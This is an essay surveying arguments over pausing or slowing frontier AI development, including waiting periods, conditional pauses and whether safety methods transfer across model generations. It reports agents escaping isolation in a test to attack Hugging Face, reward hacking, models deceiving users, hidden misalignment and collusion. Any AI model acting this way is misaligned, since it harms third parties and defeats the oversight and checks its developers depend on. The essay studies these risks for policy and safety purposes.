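Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues against long pauses by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but the disease can kill him while he waits. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million over a ten-year pause. Superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

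His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If safe superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

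Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety work advances. For a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives these delays:

- If risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, launch immediately, because waiting gains too little.
- If it falls by 10% a year, wait about nine years.
- If it falls by 50% a year, wait about four years, because most of the work is soon done.

In Bostrom's model, a long pause is worthwhile for existing people only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but not rapid progress. This is awkward for anyone who wants to stop first and decide about research later, because in the model the rate of that progress largely determines whether stopping was worth it.

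He also considers safety tests that become available over time. The best plan is then to launch sooner if systems keep passing and later if they keep failing, which works better than any fixed delay. This supports ending a pause when a condition is met, provided decision-makers act on the test results.

Bostrom's greatest worry about an effective international ban is that it might become permanent. People who are neither old nor sick have a personal interest in waiting decades. By then, a new generation may be in charge, with its own reasons for delay. Competition would normally prevent this, but the danger grows when a coordinated international body has broad discretion over timing. A treaty that leaves the conditions for resuming to be settled later creates such a body. However, a later generation can still lift a ban that has lasted too long, as long as civilisation survives, though this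 would not help the people who died in the meantime.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favours moving quickly towards general AI, with a brief pause before full deployment, but he denies that his models imply any particular policy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, which also counts future generations. He found in earlier work that, from that perspective, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. A permanent ban is harder to defend in this way because it would deny the benefits to every future generation too.

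## Slowing development and using the time for alignment

Supporters of a slowdown worry most about a sudden acceleration in AI development. Companies already use AI models to help build the next ones. If each generation is better at this work than the last, it can help build its successor sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model builds its successor with no human involved.

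AI development could slow down and still move faster than it does today. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball of OpenAI says he and most of the supporters he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still well above today's. That makes the idea easier to accept for people who want AI's benefits soon, but it doesn't address the concerns of those who think development is already too fast.

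### A letter from inside the companies

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

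People could therefore sign without agreeing on whether the time to slow down had come. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. By an early count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatures show that many of the best-known people in the industry support having the option, but the count gives little indication of what the large majority who did not sign think.

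The letter is vague about what the time would be for. It mentions emerging risks, security measures and oversight. Soares objected that human security measures would be futile against machines improving their own intelligence, and asked how oversight would solve the problem.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic, a signatory who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, was more specific about what he would like to do with slower development. He would work on interpretability, a better science of how AI behaviour develops, stronger control mechanisms and automating alignment research. He would also build up independent auditors, give them plenty of practice at overseeing the companies, and investigate individual cases of AI misbehaviour in depth.

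A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes came close to stating an exit condition. Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and that until they can, the world needs the option of a slowdown. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted preparations that would also make an indefinite ban possible. Another OpenAI signatory promised to fight any pause that turned into a series of requirements nobody could meet.

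Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation has described experiments that an ordinary researcher at a top laboratory could start now. Several concern "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task instead of doing it. In one, researchers would remove every loophole that earlier models found in their training tasks, then train a new model on the repaired tasks to see whether it still cheats. In another, they would vary the computing power of the model being trained and of the system that grades it, to find the balance that keeps cheating lowest. He also suggests building better monitors and studying the conditions under which models collude.

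Shavit contrasts this with patching whichever cheat turned up most often in the latest training run. He says patches keep models usable for a while, but the underlying problems keep growing. He believes that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers work on the deeper projects. If he is right, a slowdown alone would help less than a change in priorities. An extra year would add 20 person-years of work from those 20 people, but 100 colleagues moved to the same projects would do as much in about ten weeks. Extra staff can't fully replace extra time, because some experiments take a fixed time however many people work on them, but a company can reassign researchers without waiting for its rivals.

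### Why Amodei wants another year or two

Amodei makes the fullest argument for a slowdown from the head of an AI company in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models offer endless insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He therefore argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment.

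Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that the time was necessary as well as useful. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. And in July, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026). The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

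The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would spend the time on alignment, interpretability, testing and what he calls operational excellence, which means doing known things carefully. Anthropic evidently needs some of the latter, since Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that similar but milder incidents at his own company came partly from failures to filter out broken training environments. Fixing that requires staff and patience but no scientific breakthrough. Interpretability does require scientific progress, since Amodei says that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

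The word "greatly" is stronger than necessary for the argument. By Carlsmith's figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by about one percentage point. Fewer broken training environments and more thorough tests might well achieve that. Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't depend on whether two years would be enough to make superintelligence safe, which is a much harder question.

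It does depend on other companies. Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic has committed itself to only the first:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its offices, systems and staff, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. American firms would need an exemption from antitrust law to discuss this.
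3. Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles and places at the very edge of what is possible.

A company that slowed down alone would gain very little time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it needs to use that time for alignment. On either estimate, the year or two has to come from the second and third steps.

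### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes that Congress should legislate on five principles. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises them:

- Companies must assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders test models and can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
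- Evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- After training a new model, a company must wait before using it to develop the next one.
- Regulators can block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards do not match.

The fifth principle would write into law the conditional pause that companies have so far adopted as policy. It could be the strongest of the five because it has no time limit. Its effect would depend on where Congress set the thresholds and who decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

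Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they complied with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that mandatory risk reports would do much by themselves. A company could satisfy the legal wording with a report that revealed little.

Others reject the plan for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

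### How much time a waiting period buys

The fourth principle is a waiting period, and it is the only principle with specific numbers. As an experiment, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses any newly trained model that advances the frontier to do research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He likens the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away. The wait gives people time to study the new model before it helps develop its successor.

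The delay is shorter than the wait, because research on the next model continues with the help of older models. Suppose a new model would make this research *s* times as fast. During a wait of *W* days, researchers working at the old speed get through what would have taken *W*/*s* days at the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by

*W*(1 − 1/*s*) days,

as long as the next model would take longer than the wait to build. The table shows the delay per generation.

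| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait resembles a control rod in one respect, because it delays development only slightly while AI gives modest help, and more as AI speeds up the work further. However, the delay can never exceed the length of the wait.

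Given that limit, 14 days looks very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, and calls even this optimistic. Without extensions, Anthropic's own 14-day rule would add at most 84 days over six generations, though Anthropic describes the rule as a first small step. To gain a full year, each wait would have to delay the next model by about 61 days. A 90-day wait would do that if every new model made research slightly more than three times as fast. A 60-day wait would fall just short whatever the speed-up. So the law Amodei proposes, also without extensions, might gain the lower end of his year or two.

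The exemption for safety research could weaken the rule further, because a company has to decide which research counts. A better way to detect cheating during training, for example, can make the next model both safer and more capable.

Häggström also objects to the idea of a speed limit. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. When Amodei's first essay appeared, Häggström compared its proposal to slowing down to 50. After the second, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. The comparison is apt if developers can't see the danger before they reach it, but slowing down is reasonable if they can see it in time to stop.

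### Knowing when to stop

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build the technology safely.

Mowshowitz thinks the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition is about the difficulty of reaching an agreement. Amodei's second reason is about what would be lost by waiting.

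Mowshowitz's main criticism is of the third. He thinks Amodei asserts it without arguing for it, and doesn't explain how he would find out if it were false. The promise to stop works only if the company can tell when it should. A slowdown therefore needs a test for when continuing has become unsafe, much as a halt needs one for when resuming is safe. The test for a slowdown may be harder to apply honestly, because the company applying it is earning money from the work it would have to stop.

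Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to an answer in Amodei's own plan. They could publish their conclusions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked. That would make it harder for the company to ignore bad news. But Mowshowitz says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, evaluators could report only the problems they can detect, and someone would still have to decide beforehand which findings were bad enough to justify stopping.

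In an essay also published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence until developers have shown adequate safeguards. This limit would stay in place until somebody met the condition, so it puts more pressure on companies to do the safety work than a waiting period, which ends even if nobody has learned anything, unless an agency extends it. The limit is also harder to define. Current models are far better than most people at mathematics and at breaking into computers, but less impressive elsewhere, so a regulator would have to choose which abilities count.

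### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would use both methods. States would slow development for about a decade, stop at a ceiling, and move on to superintelligence only when they had good reason to trust it. The project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how this might go. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

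The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China that later expands to include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies and can verify what the others are doing. Kokotajlo proposes four principles for the agreement.

The first is to buy time by banning runaway self-improvement while allowing steady progress each year. The second is for companies to publish almost everything about how they train models, while keeping customers' conversations private. Safety researchers could then build on one another's work, and outsiders could see which values a company was putting into its models. The third is to spread the technology widely, so that several companies and countries catch up with the leader and no single group controls the most capable systems.

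The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with the possibility that the agreement collapses. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown. If countries then started racing again, they might have ten or a hundred times as much of it as when they stopped, and the race would be that much faster. Under Plan A, they would therefore destroy the data centres built since the agreement. This is a rare attempt to keep a failed pause from leaving the world worse off, but it would require governments to give up very valuable equipment when they no longer trusted one another.

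Kokotajlo thinks verification is feasible. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. A secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

In the scenario, countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is better, faster and cheaper than the best human experts. Life still changes quickly before then. The economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s. Countries then use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

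Plan A uses the years in between to work on alignment in several stages. Kokotajlo expects developers to stop and reassess more than once, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. Once people can trust the expert-level systems, those systems would take over much of the research. A member of the Plan A team said in the debate over MIRI's treaty that a safety case would allow developers to move on to more capable systems. If nobody solves alignment, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. The date of 2040 is therefore illustrative and does not commit anyone to resuming then. In the worst case, Plan A becomes a halt like MIRI's, but at a much higher level of capability.

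Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A sufficiently clever misaligned model might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't rely on finding and fixing each failure. The methods for building AI may change several times before superintelligence, and each change could undo earlier safety work. Making a system safe may also take more computing power, and so more training time. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

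The plan's supporters acknowledge that it is risky. They put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo says that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. A supporter of a halt could reply that if the plan permits an indefinite pause, the pause should come sooner, before AI matches the best experts.

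Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to do the same. One measure he mentions would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for serving customers and 20% for research and development. He expects Chinese progress to slow too, because it builds largely on American work. This partly answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but a country that learns from the leader can still catch up when the leader slows down.

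Kokotajlo thinks researchers would probably solve alignment if they had enough time and governments carried out Plan A very well, but his overall forecast is that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He gave the interview on 27 and 28 July 2026, just as the employees' letter appeared, and the letter made him more hopeful that companies and governments would choose a safer course. But his median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That would leave the US and Chinese governments little more than two years from the letter to agree on a plan for the following decade.

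## The objection that alignment research needs new frontier models

Supporters of a halt or a slowdown assume that researchers would learn something useful in the extra time. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research nonprofit EleutherAI, doubted this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thinks alignment advances through feedback, as researchers see a model misbehave, choose a correction, and check whether it worked. A pause would confine them to models they already have. The best of these in 2023 was GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

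### The years before GPT-3

Belrose treats the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as an accidental pause for alignment research. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong, and ran small experiments in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

Belrose thinks little came of this theoretical work. MIRI, the leading centre for it, later admitted that its efforts had failed. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell began a programme on "assistance games", in which a machine has to work out what a person wants. Belrose says most people now consider it irrelevant to modern AI. She also thinks theorists spread misleading ideas, such as the idea that an advanced AI would rigidly maximise some fixed goal. In her view, these ideas survived because no experiment could refute them.

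Belrose contrasts this with what followed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn hard-to-control text generators into helpful assistants. Other researchers trained models to criticise answers, which helps people judge them. Much of this work also made the models more capable, and Belrose concludes that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is on hold. She expects some good work during a pause, but also a "winter" in which plausible but false theories become orthodoxy.

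But Paul Christiano, Amodei and others introduced the modern form of learning from human feedback in 2017, in experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. Her best example of progress therefore came from the years she considers wasted. She can fairly answer that nobody knew how well the method would work on language models until there were good ones to try it on.

Another objection, from a commenter on her essay, is that MIRI's failure doesn't show that its successors are succeeding, because both approaches could be failures. Human feedback might teach a model to play a pleasant character without changing the goals it would act on when it mattered. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, we should have expected MIRI's early failure.

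A pause now would also leave researchers much better placed than in 2019. They would have models that work for hours on their own, cheat on their tasks and deceive their users, as well as the records of the July attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders could study the many models whose weights are public.

The resemblance would grow as researchers used up the easier questions about existing models. More of their work would then concern systems that nobody was allowed to build, and mistakes in it could again go uncorrected. Belrose's history is therefore better evidence against a halt of several decades than against a pause of two years.

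### Methods that go out of date

In an online discussion about what a pause would be for, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa illustrated the problem with a hypothetical figure. If a safety method that works on one generation of models has a 25% chance of failing on the next, he said, researchers' work loses a quarter of its expected value unless they can check the method on the new models.

The loss compounds, so the chance that the method still works after *n* generations without a check is 0.75ⁿ, or 75% after one generation, 42% after three and 24% after five.

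This calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every generation, that surviving one generation does not make surviving the next more likely, that a method either works or fails completely, and that nobody repairs it. Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If half of all methods have a 5% chance of failing in each generation and the other half have a 45% chance, the average failure rate in the first generation is still 25%, but 41% of the methods survive five generations, because those that remain are mostly the durable ones. Researchers can also often repair a method that partly fails.

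Assuming a constant rate could be too optimistic, though, because the first model able to fool its testers might defeat many methods at once. Kwa also pointed out that the technology may change. He compared research during a pause to improving the reliability of a Boeing 787's jet engines with access only to propeller planes from the Second World War.

Kwa's opponent in the debate had a more ambitious goal for a pause, which was to find safety principles that would hold for models of any strength. On this view, research that needs the latest model is misguided because its results will not last. Kwa doubted that anyone could find such principles without frontier models. His opponent would have accepted constant testing and repair if someone could explain why the chance of failure would fall quickly towards zero, but nobody has shown that it falls at all. If it started at 25% and halved with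 each generation, a method would have a 59% chance of surviving five generations and about a 58% chance of surviving indefinitely.

How much this matters for a pause depends on how the pause ends. If developers resume one generation at a time and test before continuing, their methods only have to work for one untested generation at a time, and researchers can fix whatever fails. If developers jump five generations beyond today's models, three-quarters of the methods will have failed, and nobody will know which. Kwa's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a sudden resumption than to a pause. He thought that a world able to agree on a pause would be more likely to test carefully afterwards.

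Developers may not always be able to proceed in careful steps. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a post on LessWrong, argues that recursive self-improvement will probably become very fast at some point. Safeguards that work when each model is slightly stronger than the last could then fail, because a single step would bring as much progress as many earlier generations did.

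### What a pause takes away

A pause gives researchers more time with today's models and postpones work on later ones. It reduces the time available to study later models only if it never ends or if development moves faster afterwards. Belrose expects faster development. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power at the end. Once the pause ended, companies could use it to produce several generations of models in quick succession, leaving researchers little time to study each.

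By a rough calculation from Kwa's figures, alignment research on current models has a 42% chance of still applying three generations later. If the models that matter are three generations away and a pause gives researchers two extra years with current models, those years are equivalent to about ten months of research that is certain to carry over. The pause is then bad for alignment only if the rush afterwards takes more than ten months of equally useful work away from researchers. That could happen after a long pause that ended abruptly, but it is much less likely after a short pause or one that governments lifted in stages.

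### Old models and slow thinking

If alignment researchers can still learn as much from current models as Amodei believes, they need time more than they need new models. That supports a pause as well as the slowdown he prefers.

Researchers' choice of models gives his view some support. Researchers at Anthropic can use some of the strongest models in the world, yet they did much of their 2026 work on automating alignment research with small, older ones. One project used Gemma-2-2B, which Google released in 2024. Another paired two small Qwen models from Alibaba, partly because each training run took less than two hours. A researcher who can run ten experiments in a day may learn more than one who waits a week for a result from the best model. The choice shows that old models are still useful, but not how many years of useful research can be done with them.

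Other researchers think the scarce resource is uninterrupted thought. Soares has argued that some problems require one person to think deeply and combine many ideas, which has historically taken decades. Hiring more people doesn't speed this up much. The LessWrong post on technical philosophy applies this to alignment, where someone may have to define concepts such as "goal" or "human value" so precisely that a far more intelligent system could not exploit the definition. According to the post, even a 15% chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years would make Anthropic's strategy of racing to the frontier look crazy.

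Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that 15% would matter but put the chance at about 5%, and later at 2–5%. He added that he might give a much higher figure for a related claim, that alignment will take years of serial research using models stronger than today's. The argument from slow thinking favours a pause only if people can do the thinking with the models they already have. If they need a stronger model every few years to correct their ideas, they need slow development rather than a complete stop, which would eventually leave them stuck.

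Belrose's objection fully applies to this kind of work, since the theorists she criticises also had years to think. This time, though, theorists could test some of their ideas. For example, someone who claims to have defined deception precisely could check whether the definition picks out lies in the outputs of existing models.

A pause would also make some experiments easier. While companies are racing, successive models differ in so many ways that nobody can say which change caused a new fault. During a pause, researchers could train the same small model repeatedly, change one thing each time, and see whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models. Kwa's opponent considered small-scale experiments a critical test for any principle meant to hold at a larger scale. Such experiments would depend on an agreement that still allowed people to train small models.

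### Whether findings have carried over

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on how often safety findings from one model hold in others. The results are mixed, and most of the experiments compare small models with larger ones of about the same age. Findings transfer more easily between such models than from one generation to the next.

In one encouraging case from interpretability, *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes how to find a "safety vector", a direction in a model's internal activity associated with safe behaviour, and alter the weights slightly to strengthen it. A vector from one model can be used in another only if both represent their internal activity with lists of numbers of the same length. No two models in the original experiments met this condition, so the researchers used two from the Qwen2.5 family, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights. They modified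 each model once with its own vector and once with the other's.

Both models became safer with the other's vector and lost little of their usefulness. The smaller model did better with the larger one's vector than with its own. Researchers in a pause would need transfer to work from weaker models to stronger ones, and here it did. But the two models are close relatives from the same generation, and direct transfer would not work on a new design with a different internal size. Researchers would have to extract a new vector from the new model, which they could do only once it existed.

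The best evidence on deception and reward hacking comes from *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. Claude read the literature, trained a small model, tested it on public benchmarks and tried again. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They closed an average of 85% of the gap for deception in Gemma-2-2B.

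The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If the starting model is the size of Gemma-2-2B, the largest would have roughly ten billion weights, still far below the frontier. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a serious gap for later generations of models, because models learn to exploit loopholes during this kind of training.

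A second experiment in the same report used a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging about weaker researchers aligning stronger models, but it is no evidence that findings from older models carry over to newer ones, because Sonnet 5 could test each attempt on the stronger model itself. Belrose says researchers need to be able to do this, and a pause would prevent them from doing it with future models.

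An earlier attempt to move a method to a production model failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Their weak model had 0.5 billion weights and their strong one 4 billion. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. The best method scored 0.97 on predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer.

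The team then tried another of its successful methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method relies on the strong model having clear preferences between pairs of answers before any further training, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way, so a better attempt might succeed.

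Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated alignment researchers*, calls the method that failed on Sonnet 4 the "most effective" one. According to the technical account, the most effective method scored 0.97, and the team does not report trying it on Sonnet 4. The failure therefore concerns one method in one attempt. Sonnet 4 is also about as old as the larger Qwen model, so the method did not fail across generations. The size, maker, data and training system all changed at once. Still, the team explains that the methods tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data on which they were discovered, which should worry people who plan to work on old models for years.

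*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does compare successive generations. It tested eight releases from four model families in two phases for harmful responses to text-only prompts and to prompts that combined text with images. The table shows how the rate of successful attacks changed between the two phases.

| Model family | Change in successful attacks | Harmfulness compared with the other families |
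|---|---|---|
| GPT | +8% | Between the extremes |
| Claude | +10% | Lowest |
| Pixtral | −7% | Highest in both phases |
| Qwen | −5% | Between the extremes |

The GPT figure combines an 18% rise for prompts with images and a 4% fall for text alone, so testing only text would have suggested that the newer models were safer. Testing one generation for safety is evidently a poor substitute for testing the next. The order of the model families was fairly stable, though, with Claude the least harmful and Pixtral the most. The study can't show whether any particular safety method stopped working, because the companies changed their models and their training at the same time.

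### What would change people's minds

None of these experiments measures Kwa's 25%, but researchers could measure it without training a new frontier model. They could collect safety methods developed on models from 2024, apply them unchanged to models from 2025 and 2026, and count how many still work. They would have to include methods that never had a follow-up paper, since those are the most likely to have failed.

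If 95% of methods survived each new generation of models, 77% would survive five generations, and people who hold Belrose's view would have much less reason to think that work on old models is wasted. If only half survived each generation, 3% would survive five. Supporters of a long halt would then have to explain why decades of work on today's models would be worth much, or plan to allow stronger models at intervals so that researchers could correct their methods. Even a high average survival rate would be little reassurance if methods that stop deception failed much more often than those that stop rude answers.

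Theorists could make a different kind of case by predicting which methods will fail on a stronger model, and why, before anyone runs the test. A series of correct predictions would answer Belrose's complaint that theory goes uncorrected without new models, but confident mistakes would support it.

Neither result would change some people's minds. MIRI's researchers expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems far beyond today's, so a good record from 2024 to 2026 would not reassure them about superintelligence. Belrose put the risk of extinction from failed alignment at only 1–2% in the discussion below her essay. At Carlsmith's figure for an average individual, eliminating a 2% risk would justify a delay of less than three years. Belrose also opposes a worldwide pause, even a workable one, because she thinks the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

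## Conditional pauses in company safety policies

A conditional pause partly answers Belrose's objection, because developers keep building new models, and researchers keep studying them, until a test shows that a model has become dangerous. People also call the rules behind it "if-then commitments". A typical one works like this:

1. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
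2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. It lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps thieves from copying the weights.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training it, releasing it, or both.
5. Work resumes when the safeguards are in place.

The condition for ending the pause is therefore set before the pause begins, unlike in Krueger's plan. A company that prepares in time never has to pause, so the threat of a pause gives its managers a reason to fund safeguards early.

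### Waiting until a model fails a test

In 2023, supporters of conditional pauses argued that they were better than a blanket ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. They said a pause that starts later would give researchers stronger models to study and might last longer, because clearer evidence of danger should make governments and companies more willing to stop. A conditional pause can also attract wide support, since almost anyone can agree that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous. It is easy to adopt because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

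Supporters conceded that a conditional pause is harder to explain to the public than a ban, and easier to game. The test might also miss the danger, so they proposed setting the threshold low. For example, a company might have to stop once a model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, each with 80% reliability. The remaining fifth of the steps would leave some margin for error. Others replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a model to fail the test may have no treaty ready when one does.

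A test at one company does not stop its rivals. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a scheme in five steps to deal with this:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
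4. The developer investigates the dangerous capability and puts adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would stop training and releasing such models, restrict access to similar ones already in use, and hold back research that could help others build them. They could not restrict access to a model whose weights were already public, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models. The developer of the failed model would isolate it, guard it against theft, find out why it failed, and try to make it safer with further training.

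The scheme could rely on public pressure, law, an agreement among developers, or a single auditor who tests several companies' models. Antitrust law is a particular obstacle, as it is to Amodei's plan.

Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. A high threshold could let a dangerous model through, while a low one could halt the whole industry several times a year. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but experts can easily agree on this while nobody has defined "sufficiently".

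### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the pledge, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

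Anthropic wrote detailed requirements for the lower levels but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more. So it had promised to pause for the most dangerous models without saying what would allow it to resume.

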